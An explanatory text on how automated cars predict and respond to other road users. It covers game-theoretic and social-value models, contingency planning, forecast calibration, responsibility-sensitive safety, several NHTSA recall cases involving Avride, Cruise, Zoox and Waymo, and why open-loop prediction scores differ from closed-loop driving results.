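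*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac and colleagues, 2019) addresses the short planning horizon by splitting the planner into two layers. The strategic layer solves a game over a longer horizon with simplified vehicle motion to decide, for example, whether to overtake now or later. The tactical layer plans the next moments with realistic motion and uses the strategic layer's values to score where each plan would leave the car. The planner can then accept a small loss now for a better position several seconds later, which it would miss with the short horizon alone.

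### Social value orientation

Both approaches have to say what the other person wants. Treating everybody as selfish fails as soon as a driver with priority waves somebody through. Social value orientation (SVO), a measure that psychologists developed by asking people to divide rewards between themselves and a stranger, adds a single number for this. It is an angle φ, and it enters a person's utility as

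U = cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other's reward)

At 0 degrees only the person's own reward counts, at 45 degrees both people's rewards count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other person's counts. A negative angle describes someone who gains from the other's loss.

Return to the unprotected left turn. An oncoming driver loses 2 by yielding, and continuing costs the turning car 4. If the driver yields, their utility is −2 cos φ. If they continue, it is −4 sin φ. Yielding is better when

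−2 cos φ > −4 sin φ, which means tan φ > 1/2

or an angle of more than about 27 degrees.

| φ | Utility of yielding | Utility of continuing | Driver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | −1.93 | 1.04 | Continues |
| 0° | −2.00 | 0 | Continues |
| 15° | −1.93 | −1.04 | Continues |
| 27° | −1.78 | −1.82 | Yields, barely |
| 45° | −1.41 | −2.83 | Yields |

The driver yields when the tangent of the angle exceeds the driver's cost divided by the other's benefit. If the oncoming car is closer and yielding means braking hard, at a cost of 6, the angle has to exceed 56 degrees. If the turning car has a long queue behind it and stands to lose 10, with the driver's cost back at 2, 11 degrees is enough. A driver with the same angle can therefore yield in one encounter and not in the next.

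Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues built a planner on this idea in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019). They learned the drivers' reward functions from recordings by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the rewards that would make the observed driving a good choice. The software then gives each driver an angle and solves for an equilibrium, in which every driver's path is the best reply to the others' paths. The solution is both a forecast of the other cars' paths and a plan for the automated car.

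They tested the merging forecasts on NGSIM, a set of recordings of American motorway traffic. Estimating each driver's SVO cut the error in predicted paths by 25 per cent. They studied unprotected left turns only in simulation. The automated car waited while selfish oncoming drivers passed, and turned when a more considerate one slowed to leave a gap.

The 25 per cent gain is real, but it was measured against the same kind of model without SVO, not against the large learned forecasters that now lead the benchmarks. It is also weak evidence that drivers have a stable social preference, because any adjustable number for each driver, updated from that driver's own motion, would probably improve a forecast. The left-turn simulation shows that the planner responds sensibly to drivers who follow the model, but it included no people, who might not follow it.

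### Estimating the angle from motion

The car cannot ask a stranger for their SVO, so it infers φ from how they drive. It starts with a probability for each possible angle, predicts the path that each angle implies, and raises the probability of the angles whose paths match what the sensors record:

p(φ | motion) ∝ p(motion | φ) · p(φ)

Suppose the oncoming car is travelling at 30 mph and the software models just two kinds of driver. A driver at 0 degrees will hold that speed, and a considerate driver at 45 degrees will brake gently at 2 m/s². The software starts with a 30 per cent probability that the driver is considerate, and its position measurements have a typical error of half a metre. After t seconds the two predicted positions differ by ½·2·t², or t² metres. The table shows the updated probability, calculated from the latest position alone, if the car is exactly where the considerate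 driver would be.

| Time observed | Difference between the predictions | Probability of 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.25 m | 33% |
| 1.0 s | 1.0 m | 76% |
| 1.5 s | 2.25 m | Over 99% |

The estimate is nearly useless for the first half-second and nearly certain a second later. Using speed as well would make it reliable somewhat sooner. Either way, it improves only once the other driver has begun to yield, and by then a simple rule based on braking would have detected that too. The angle is more useful when the car has observed a driver for longer, as in a merging queue where the driver has already let one car in or closed up to keep one out.

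A car can also learn about other drivers by provoking a reaction. In a companion method that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2016, the car nudges towards another lane and judges from the other driver's reaction how attentive they are. Human drivers do something similar when they creep into a junction. Testing people this way shifts some of the risk onto them.

### Where the theory strains

The first difficulty is that the payoffs of 2 and 4 above are invented, and a driver's motion alone is not enough to infer both the payoffs and the angle. A driver at 45 degrees yields in the example, but so would one at 15 degrees whose loss from yielding was 1 instead of 2, and so would a wholly selfish driver who was slowing to turn right anyway. All three move the same way until the last one turns. This hardly matters for predicting the next second, since any of the explanations gives the right forecast,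 but it does matter when the planner uses the estimate in a new situation or relies on a seemingly considerate driver to keep yielding.

A deeper problem is that a game can have several equilibria, and the theory doesn't settle which one people will reach. Two cars at a merge may each solve the same game correctly but choose different equilibria, so that both go. A numerical solver usually returns the equilibrium nearest its first guess. For people, traffic rules and starting positions usually determine which one they reach. A planner can likewise settle on one by keeping each equilibrium as a separate mode and using the other car's motion to infer which one applies. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters et al., 2020) developed this approach. The result is a joint forecast of both cars' motion in which the game explains each mode.

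Computing time limits how much of the game a car can solve. If two drivers each choose among five actions at eight successive moments, there are 5¹⁶ possible sequences, about 153 billion, and a third driver multiplies that by 5⁸, or nearly 400,000. Sadigh and colleagues avoid the full search by improving one plan step by step, and Fisac and colleagues by modelling the distant future more simply. Both shortcuts make it less certain that the resulting plan is the best one.

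The most serious objection to game-theoretic models is that people may not reason this way. In the coupled simulator, drivers made decisions at a few key moments and held a constant acceleration in between, whereas somebody maximising utility would adjust continuously. A companion paper, *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), instead models drivers as acting when the risk they perceive becomes unacceptable, without computing a best reply to each other. Pedestrians who step out in front of the faster of two cars because it appears to grow more slowly as it approaches misjudge the risk of a collision. People who credit their decisions to eye contact they could not have made also seem not to know how they decide.

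Defenders of utility models can answer that a model can predict what people do without describing how they reason, and that people's errors are themselves systematic. *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. It combines game theory with noisy perception, beliefs about the other's intentions and evidence accumulation, in which impressions build up until they reach a threshold and trigger a decision. The full model accounted for patterns in real encounters between drivers and pedestrians that simpler versions could not, and it predicted outcomes in data that had not been used to fit it. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) also covers evidence accumulation in traffic. Such models predict both whether and when somebody will start to move, and the planner needs both predictions.

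Recent versions learn much of this from data. Lee and Domeyer describe a 2025 game-theoretic model of drivers and cyclists at a junction without signals, based on recordings from Sweden. The drivers relied mainly on movement, but a cyclist's glances and pedalling also influenced whether they yielded. Professional drivers yielded less often. A camera can detect the cyclists' cues, which could inform the payoffs or the estimate of φ.

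Wang, Ebel and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead of hand-set rules to model a pedestrian with human limits. The simulated pedestrian sees only some of the vehicles and misjudges distances. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses whether to stop, walk, run or step back, and each change of movement takes effect after an average delay of 0.35 seconds. It learns a policy that balances safety against time, waiting and effort. The researchers report that it reproduces ten documented behaviours that were not written in by hand, including speed-dependent gap acceptance, impatience, and turning back after a false start.

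The pedestrian in this model treats cars as part of its surroundings rather than as players in a game. Yet when cars yield more often, it crosses more directly and takes less evasive action, which is a mild form of what the game of chicken predicts for cars that always wait. The model is meant for testing automated cars in simulation, where people who react plausibly are more useful than recorded ones who cannot react. Matching general patterns does not show whether it also predicts a particular stranger's behaviour better than a learned model does.

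### Avride's lane changes

Mistakes about yielding can cause crashes that look ordinary. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which runs automated cars in Dallas and Austin with a supervising operator in the driving seat. Avride has offered rides in Dallas through Uber's app since December 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation, identifies 16 crashes, one with an alleged minor injury. NHTSA watched video of each. The cars had changed lanes into or across the path of vehicles close beside them, failed to slow for vehicles that were stopped, slow or entering their lane, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the way. NHTSA wrote that this may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

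Platform Aeronaut, a website that republishes crash reports from NHTSA's list, has three filed by Avride that describe lane changes. In *Report 31101-13616* (2026), an Avride car came up behind a parked pickup in December 2025, moved left to pass it and touched a van in the next lane. In *Report 31101-13624* (2026), from the same month, a car moving right at 7 mph hit the rear of a heavy truck going straight. In *Report 31101-14150* (2026), a car changing lanes in slow traffic in February hit the rear corner of a pickup that was already mostly past it.

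The van crash fits a planner that relied on the other driver to make room. The other two crashes fit less well, because the truck and the pickup were already ahead and the Avride car struck them near the back. The car may have misjudged their length, their speed or its own clearance. These explanations are inferences from short company narratives, none of which describes what the software predicted.

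The company told reporters that the cars were mostly travelling slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events, according to The Autopian's *This autonomous vehicle firm is being investigated for crashes*. In August the company filed a recall covering 223 vehicles. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), describes cars that could veer, merge or change lanes without yielding to a vehicle alongside or keeping a safe distance from it, with too little warning for the operator to intervene. It reports 21 incidents, compared with 16 in NHTSA's opening document, and does not explain the difference.

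In these documents, neither NHTSA nor Avride attributes the crashes to prediction. NHTSA describes behaviour and leaves the technical causes to the investigation. Avride says the cause is that the system "may execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". This could mean that a sensor missed the van, the software forecast that the van would slow down, or the planner accepted too small a gap. The remedy restricts sideways movement and blocks lane changes when the software identifies a potential conflict. Identifying a conflict requires some forecast of the other vehicle's movement, but Avride does not say in the filing whether the forecasts changed.

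Avride says it fixed the defect before the investigation began, releasing the fixes between January and March 2026 and installing them on every affected car by 27 April. A further update, still rolling out in August, warns the operator of an impending collision. *Report 31101-14818* (2026), on Platform Aeronaut, describes a crash in Austin that April in which an Avride car signalled, moved left to get round a stationary work truck and struck a pickup driving straight on in the left lane. The report lists the software version as RC-03-27, one number later than the release that Avride says completed the fix. The manoeuvre appears to be the one the fixes were meant to prevent, but this is a single crash, it is not among those NHTSA listed when it opened its investigation, and the report assigns no fault.

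## When the car acts on a wrong forecast about another vehicle

Avride did not name prediction as the cause of its crashes, but Cruise, Zoox and Waymo did in four other recall filings. In each case the software misjudged what another vehicle would do, and a collision followed. A wrong forecast does more harm the more heavily the planner relies on it.

### From a forecast to a decision

Suppose another car is crossing the road ahead of the automated car and will either clear the lane or stop halfway across. The simplest planner treats the most likely outcome as certain, so it behaves the same way whether the other outcome has a probability of 1 per cent or 40 per cent.

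A more careful planner works out what each plan would cost in each mode and weights the costs by the probabilities:

expected cost of a plan = Σ p(mode) · cost of the plan in that mode

In this invented example, driving on through the gap carries a penalty of 0 if the other car clears it and 100 if it stops. Braking early carries a penalty of 3 either way. If the forecast gives a 99 per cent chance that the other car will clear the lane, the average penalty for driving on is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the planner drives on. At 90 per cent the average penalty is 10, so it brakes. The planner switches from driving on to braking when the forecast chance falls below 97 per cent.

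Suppose the software gives a 99 per cent chance that the other car will clear the lane, in encounters where it does so only 90 per cent of the time. The planner drives on every time, for an average penalty of 10, although braking would have carried a penalty of 3. In 1,000 encounters, the car meets 100 stopped cars instead of the ten forecast. The opposite mistake is less serious here. If the software gives 90 per cent when the true figure is 99, the car brakes needlessly, for a penalty of 3 instead of 1.

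### Keeping both futures open

A planner can often ease off the accelerator and track the other car for another second before deciding. Suppose the penalty for waiting is 1 if the other car clears the lane and 4 if it stops.

| Plan | Other car clears the lane | Other car stops | Average cost at 99% | Average cost at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Brake early | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
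| Ease off, then decide | 1 | 4 | 1.03 | 1.30 |

When the probability is 90 per cent, easing off is by far the best plan. At 99 per cent, easing off and driving on are almost equally good, so a planner that eases off anyway loses little if it has the probability wrong.

Engineers call this contingency planning. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the planner computes one path per mode and all the paths share the same opening stretch. The car drives only the start of that stretch before the software plans again with new observations. The paths may separate at the branching time, when the planner expects to be able to tell the modes apart. In this formulation every path has to avoid a collision, however improbable its mode, and the probabilities affect only which of the safe plans the car prefers.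 In the example, that would rule out driving on while "stops" remains one of the modes.

Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, used the MTR forecaster to compare these approaches in 100 simulated merges with three other vehicles.

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
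| Plans for the likeliest mode only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s |
| One plan that suits four modes throughout | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s |
| Two branches | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s |

The planner that tried to satisfy every mode with a single plan was safe but overly cautious, because it didn't account for the information the car would receive in the next second. Branching removed the collisions without making the car overly cautious. However, the simulated drivers followed a standard car-following formula, and real drivers are less regular. No collisions in 100 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent.

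The branching time is hard to set. If the paths separate too early, the car commits to one while the forecast is still uncertain, but if they separate too late, it may miss the gap. At one simulated junction, Bouzidi and colleagues' software estimated that the forecast would take 1.7 seconds to become certain enough, but the car could keep both options open for only 0.9 seconds. The planner replaced one path with a more cautious one that allowed the longer wait.

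Overconfident forecasts can still cause errors in two ways. First, planners limit the number of branches to save computing time. Bouzidi and colleagues' planner merges modes that leave the car similar room and, if too many groups remain, keeps only the most probable ones. It can therefore discard a real possibility that was given too low a probability. Second, the planner needs a rule for when one outcome is probable enough to commit to. Zheng and colleagues give 95 per cent as an illustrative threshold, and note that such a commitment is only as reliable as the calibration of the probabilities.

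*CoPlanner* (2025) describes a learned version of the idea that handles probability differently. The model generates several possible futures for each opening stretch and averages the plan's score over them with equal weights, so an unlikely future counts only if the model happens to generate it.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it gives a 90 per cent chance happen 90 per cent of the time. Researchers check this by grouping forecasts by stated probability and counting how often those in each group came true. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports such a test, in which the stated probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. The test counted a predicted path as correct if it was closer to the actual path than the model's other predictions, so a path could be counted as correct and still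 be some way from what happened.

Other forecasters do worse. The pedestrian forecaster in *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021) was overconfident at every horizon, with an average gap of 8.6 per cent between predicted and observed probability. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw score by a constant T before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability. With T at 2.1, a predicted probability of 99 per cent becomes 90. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) explains that this doesn't change the trained model and needs only a set of recordings held back from training. Temperature scaling cut the pedestrian forecaster's gap to 6.4 per cent. Training the model to spread some probability over positions near the true one worked better, cutting the gap to 4.6 per cent.

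Adjusting all forecasts by the same constant cannot fix a model that is overconfident only in unusual situations, and the usual check can miss the problem. For example, a model might make 10,000 forecasts that each give a 99 per cent chance that a car will clear the lane. If 60 cars stop in 9,900 ordinary encounters, and 40 stop in 100 encounters with a car creeping out of a driveway, then 1 per cent stop overall and the model is calibrated on average. But its forecasts for the creeping cars should have been 60 per cent.

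Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their survey of motion prediction. They write that current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in novel or interactive ones, and that calibration has received far less attention than other parts of the field.

The standard scores don't help much in judging whether a model's probabilities are accurate. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced Waymo's motion dataset, points out that minADE ignores confidence, and recommends mAP because it penalises confident errors. But if a model inflated all its probabilities without changing their order, its mAP would stay the same and a planner that used those probabilities would drive worse.

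There is some evidence that better calibration improves planning. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) reports that a planner moving among recorded pedestrians reached its goal more often when its forecaster was much better calibrated, though it took longer routes and waited more. Small improvements in calibration made no visible difference, and lowering the average position error did not reliably help the planner reach its goal more often. Shah and colleagues show one traffic scene in which a forecaster without class probabilities did not predict that a nearby vehicle might turn right, and the planner took a jerky path that did not account for the turn. With forecasts from HAICU, which uses class probabilities, the same planner kept clear of the possible turn.

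### Guarding against the worst case

A planner can also do without probabilities and ask what the other driver could do at worst. The best-known version is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Its rule for following another car gives a minimum distance:

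d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The front car may brake at up to b_max at any moment. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at no less than b_min. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car travels while braking to a stop. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

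Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, and the rear car takes 0.3 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s² or harder (b_min). If the front car can brake at up to 7 m/s² (b_max), the rear car must stay about 11 metres back. That distance rises to 14 metres if the front car can brake at 9 m/s², and would be 24 metres if it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a very high b_max makes the car so defensive that traffic cannot flow, and they want regulators to set the values. A company that limits its own car's braking, as Uber did in Tempe, has to lower b_min to match.

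*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that cars obeying RSS's rules for travel along a lane do not collide, provided other drivers behave as the rules assume. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) gives a joking example of a case the rules do not cover, in which a comet stops the car ahead dead. But a car that runs into a stationary lorry stops almost as suddenly.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a gap in the formula. It compares where the two cars stop, so it can miss a crash that happens before they stop. A rear car that closes in fast but has much better brakes could hit the front car while both are slowing, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The original proof avoids this by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car might. One of the three worked at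 Intel, which was then using RSS in its Mobileye test cars. The three added a correction, and warned that nobody knows the exact grip or brake condition of either car and that a distance safe on an icy hill would be absurdly long on a dry, flat road.

RSS remains in use, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving software that runs partly outside the car. RSS limits the damage from a bad forecast, but the car still needs forecasts. It has to know which vehicles might enter its path and, as with hidden pedestrians, cannot assume the worst about all of them.

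### Cruise, June 2022: a car that did not turn right

On 3 June 2022 a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn in San Francisco. An oncoming vehicle was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which gives Cruise's own account, the software predicted that the vehicle would turn right. That turn would have taken it into the side street the Cruise car was about to enter, so the software's reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. The other vehicle left the turning lane, went straight on and struck the right rear of the Cruise car.

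The vehicle's lane was good evidence that it would turn right, but its speed was evidence against it. A rough calculation, which is not in the filing, shows that a car turning on a 12-metre radius with sideways grip of 7 m/s² can do about 20 mph, and would need nearly four times that grip at 40 mph. The filing does not give the vehicle's distance, so it might still have had room to slow down. But a forecaster that weighed speed properly should have kept "goes straight" as a serious possibility. In Tempe, too, the software seems to have given more weight to the road user's lane than to how the road user was moving.

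Braking is usually the cautious choice, but here it stopped the car in the path that its software had judged the other vehicle unlikely to take. Cruise wrote that the software had to choose between two risks and took the one with less potential for a serious collision. That may be a fair description of the last second, but a contingency planner would have made the choice before the car entered the junction, when waiting would have been safe whichever way the other vehicle went.

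Cruise suspended unprotected left turns and shrank its operating area. On 6 July it updated the software on all 80 cars to improve prediction in conditions like these, and concluded that the new version would have avoided the crash. According to the police report, the other driver was mostly at fault. Shepardson (2022) reported in *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* that two people were injured, a fact Cruise left out of the filing.

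### Zoox, April 2025: a car that stopped

The collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 closely matches the invented example of the gap. A passenger car was edging out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi travelling at more than 40 mph. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox says its software made an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep coming. The car stopped, and the robotaxi, which had planned its path on the assumption that the car would move on, could not change the plan in time. Nobody was hurt.

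Carrier Management (2025) adds that the robotaxi had slowed and steered right, which is not in the filing. If the other car came from the right, as cars leaving a driveway on an American street often do, steering right would have taken the robotaxi behind it only if the other car kept going.

A driver who creeps out of a driveway is usually looking for a gap and may go or stop at any moment. The faster an automated car is moving, the less time its planner has to wait and see. With the braking assumed earlier for an emergency stop, a car needs 28 metres to stop from 40 mph, or 1.6 seconds of travel at that speed, compared with 12 metres and 1.1 seconds from 25 mph. A robotaxi at 25 mph could have recovered from the same wrong forecast after the other car stopped. This probably explains why Zoox found in simulation that the fault caused collisions only above 40 mph.

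Zoox paused all its driverless cars, then resumed two days later on roads with speed limits below 40 mph. By 17 April it had updated every vehicle on public roads, and the recall covered 270 vehicles. The filing describes the remedy only as a software update that addresses the issue, so we don't know whether Zoox made the forecast less confident or the planner less dependent on it.

### When the motion model does not fit the vehicle

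Forecasts also rely on a motion model, a set of rules for how a given object can move. For cars a common choice is the bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one. Bouzidi and colleagues use it to plan their own car's path:

ẋ = v·cos ψ,  ẏ = v·sin ψ,  ψ̇ = v·tan δ / l

Here v is speed, ψ the heading, δ the steering angle and l the distance between the axles. A vehicle in this model can move only in the direction it points. This assumption works well for ordinary driving and lets a forecaster detect a lane change from a slight turn of the vehicle's body.

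Anything that another vehicle pulls behaves differently. Its speed comes from the vehicle in front, and its heading θ normally swings into line with the heading of the vehicle in front, ψ, at a rate of

θ̇ = (v/L)·sin(ψ − θ)

where L is the distance from the joint to the rear wheels. With L at 4 metres and a speed of 20 mph, an angle of 20 degrees shrinks to about 2 degrees in a second.

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has a flexible joint in the middle, after the bus pulled out from a stop in front of it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software first detected both sections of the bus, but then the rear section blocked its view of the front. The software kept predicting that the front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow, when the bus was actually braking. Cruise's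 *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* reports that the impact was at about 10 mph and caused minor damage and no injuries.

The software correctly treated the sections as connected, but it used the connection only to predict the rear's motion from the front's. It could also have inferred, when the rear slowed, that the front had slowed too. The rear was in plain view, and its track would have shown the braking. Unlike the Tempe software, which discarded an object's history too readily, this software kept using an old forecast despite new measurements. A following-distance check like the one in RSS would have ignored the front section and assumed that the visible rear could brake at any moment. It might not have prevented the crash entirely, since the bus had just pulled into the lane and may have left little room.

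Cruise traced the error to a release from 12 January and replaced the software on 300 cars two days after the crash.

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was driving along the central turning lane, towing a pickup that faced backwards at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed, neither Waymo car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

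In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo says the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned. These were probably its front wheels, because the pickup was facing backwards. Turned wheels keep pulling the body to one side, so it settles at a constant angle instead of swinging into line. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo attributes the wrong prediction to this "persistent orientation mismatch" but doesn't state what the software predicted.

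Both of the models above would have failed. A forecaster that expected an ordinary trailer would have predicted that the pickup would swing back behind the truck, out of the Waymo car's way, within about a second. One that used the bicycle model would have predicted that the pickup would move along its own heading. At 20 mph and an angle of 20 degrees, that means a sideways drift of 3 metres every second, most of a lane's width, when the pickup was not drifting at all. The constant-velocity formula, which ignores heading, would have predicted the pickup's path almost perfectly.

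That formula makes much larger errors than a learned forecaster on ordinary traffic, so it can't replace one. But a planner could treat a sharp disagreement between the two as a warning that an object is not moving as expected for its type, and keep a plan for each forecast. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January.

### Rare events and the record of them

Cruise called its bus collision "exceptionally rare" and said its left-turn crash was the only such incident in over 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. Waymo called the towed pickup a rare scenario and noted that its cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver. Such crashes probably are rare, and three of the four were minor. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox also updated the software on their whole fleets within five weeks of each crash, which nobody can do with human drivers.

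A single event is too few to estimate a rate precisely, however. For one event in 123,560 turns, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 5 million to one in 22,000. The total also includes turns with no oncoming traffic, in which this error could not occur. The recalled release was three weeks old at the time of the crash, and Cruise did not specify how many of the turns its cars had made using that release.

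Cars may also fail often in a situation that is itself rare. Tow trucks seldom pull pickups like this one, but both Waymo cars known to have come up behind it hit it. Two human drivers might each have made a mistake independently, but cars with identical software tend to repeat the same one, so their error rate in an unusual scene can be close to 100 per cent even when their rate per mile is tiny. Each filing covers one narrow combination of circumstances, so it can accurately describe a rare event even though prediction failures as a whole are more common.

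In each filing, the company wrote that its software may have wrongly predicted another vehicle's movement. NHTSA (2025) likewise summarised the danger in the Zoox case as a wrong prediction that makes a crash more likely. Cruise was the least direct, since it described the left-turn defect mainly as hard braking and mentioned the prediction under safety risk. Cruise was also reluctant to file. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) shows that NHTSA suggested the recall and that the company agreed "in deference to the agency's position". Waymo, too, filed only after five discussions with NHTSA.

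Cruise and Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank, and Zoox used it to repeat the description. None of the filings includes the number of near misses, the other vehicle's distance when the forecast went wrong, or any outside test of the fix. Most importantly, no company published the probability its software assigned to the forecast it acted on, or to what the other vehicle then did. If the forecast didn't include what the other vehicle did, the forecaster needs a new mode or a better motion model. If the forecast included it but gave it too low a probability, the forecaster needs recalibrating. If the probability was reasonable and the planner ignored it, the forecaster was not the main problem.

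## What prediction scores say about safe driving

Nearly all the forecasting scores in the earlier sections come from open-loop tests, which compare predictions with a recording, so the model's output can't change the scene. In a closed-loop test, the software drives the car, in simulation or on a road, and its actions affect what happens next. The two kinds of test can rank the same programs in opposite orders.

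### Why the two tests disagree

Small errors build up only in a closed loop. Suppose a planner steers one degree too far to the right at 30 mph. After half a second the car is 12 centimetres off course. This barely affects an open-loop score, and the next prediction starts from the human driver's position. When the planner is actually driving, the error carries over. If the planner doesn't correct it, the car is 1.2 metres off course after five seconds. Human drivers rarely use that part of the road, so the training data contain few examples of it.

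In a recording, everybody else's movements also stay the same whatever the software under test does. If a pedestrian crossed because the recorded driver slowed down, that pedestrian still crosses even if the software would have kept its speed.

Some errors also matter far more than others of the same size. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, 27 metres from a person who is walking along the pavement 0.3 metres from the kerb. The car will draw level with them in two seconds, with its near side half a metre from the kerb. To stop before reaching them, it has to start braking now, at about 4 m/s². Each forecast in the table is wrong by exactly one metre after two seconds.

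| What the person does | Forecast | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the pavement | One metre too far along the pavement | Drives on, correctly |
| Stays on the pavement | 0.7 metres into the road | Brakes for nothing |
| Steps 0.7 metres into the road | In the road, but one metre too far along it | Brakes and stops, if it leaves more than a metre to spare |
| Steps 0.7 metres into the road | Stays on the pavement | Hits the person |

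If the errors grow steadily from zero, the average displacement errors are also equal. All four forecasts would then get the same score on a benchmark that uses these measures.

### Forecasters inside a driving loop

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight forecasters, ranging from one that assumed constant velocity to neural networks that use the map and the other road users. The team first measured each forecaster's error on recordings from SUMMIT, a simulator built on CARLA. They then had a car in the same simulator use each forecaster's predictions, in 50 scenarios per experiment, with a simple planner and with one that allows for uncertainty. The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness, where safety meant how rarely anything came within a metre of the car.

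Average error on the recordings did not predict how well the car drove. With the more sophisticated planner, the car even tended to drive better when its forecaster had larger errors, a pattern the team dismissed as implausible. The team then measured error while the car was driving, by comparing the forecasts with what other road users did around it, and this error matched driving quality much better. The published figures seem to imply correlations of about −0.8 for the simple planner and −0.5 for the other, where −1 would be a perfect match, compared with about 0 and +0.65 for error on the recordings. By the team's calculation, the difference between a fixed recording and a scene that responds to the car explained 77 per cent of the mismatch for one planner and 70 per cent for the other.

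Computing time also affected the driving score. When the simulation ran in real time, the constant-velocity forecaster, which takes 1 millisecond per prediction, scored 0.75, while LaneGCN, a neural network that takes 24 milliseconds, scored 0.64. When the simulation ran 30 times slower so that the planner could keep up, they scored 0.76 and 0.74.

The experiment included only eight forecasters, which is a small sample for estimating a correlation. It also used simulated road users, and much stronger forecasters have appeared since. Even so, it shows that lower error on recordings does not guarantee better driving.

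### A planner that drives well and predicts badly

Many planners learn by imitation, predicting what the human driver in a recording did next. The nuPlan benchmark, which holds 1,300 hours of recorded driving, scores planners from 0 to 100 in two ways. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human's over eight seconds. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives for 15 seconds and earns points for progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and keeping clear of others. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the score for that scene to zero.

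Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran learned planners against the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead:

acceleration = a·(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the target gap. The acceleration limit a and the exponent δ are set by hand. On an empty road the car speeds up until it reaches v₀, and it brakes as the gap shrinks.

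| Planner | Closed loop, other cars react | Closed loop, other cars replayed | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN, the best earlier learned planner in closed loop | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open, a small imitation network | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed, an extended IDM | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 80 | 94 | 100 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although it receives only the centre line of its route and the car's own recent motion, and no information about other road users.

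PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths from IDM, simulates each one and picks the best. It checks for collisions by forecasting that everyone else will keep moving at a constant velocity. Removing these forecasts cut its score from 92 to 86. With them, it beat every learned planner in the comparison, even though constant velocity is the crudest kind of forecast.

PDM-Hybrid shows the mismatch most clearly. It keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's path and uses a network to change only the rest. The simulator steers by those two seconds alone, so the car drives exactly as before, but the open-loop score doubles. An early version beat 24 other teams to win the 2023 nuPlan contest, which counted both kinds of score.

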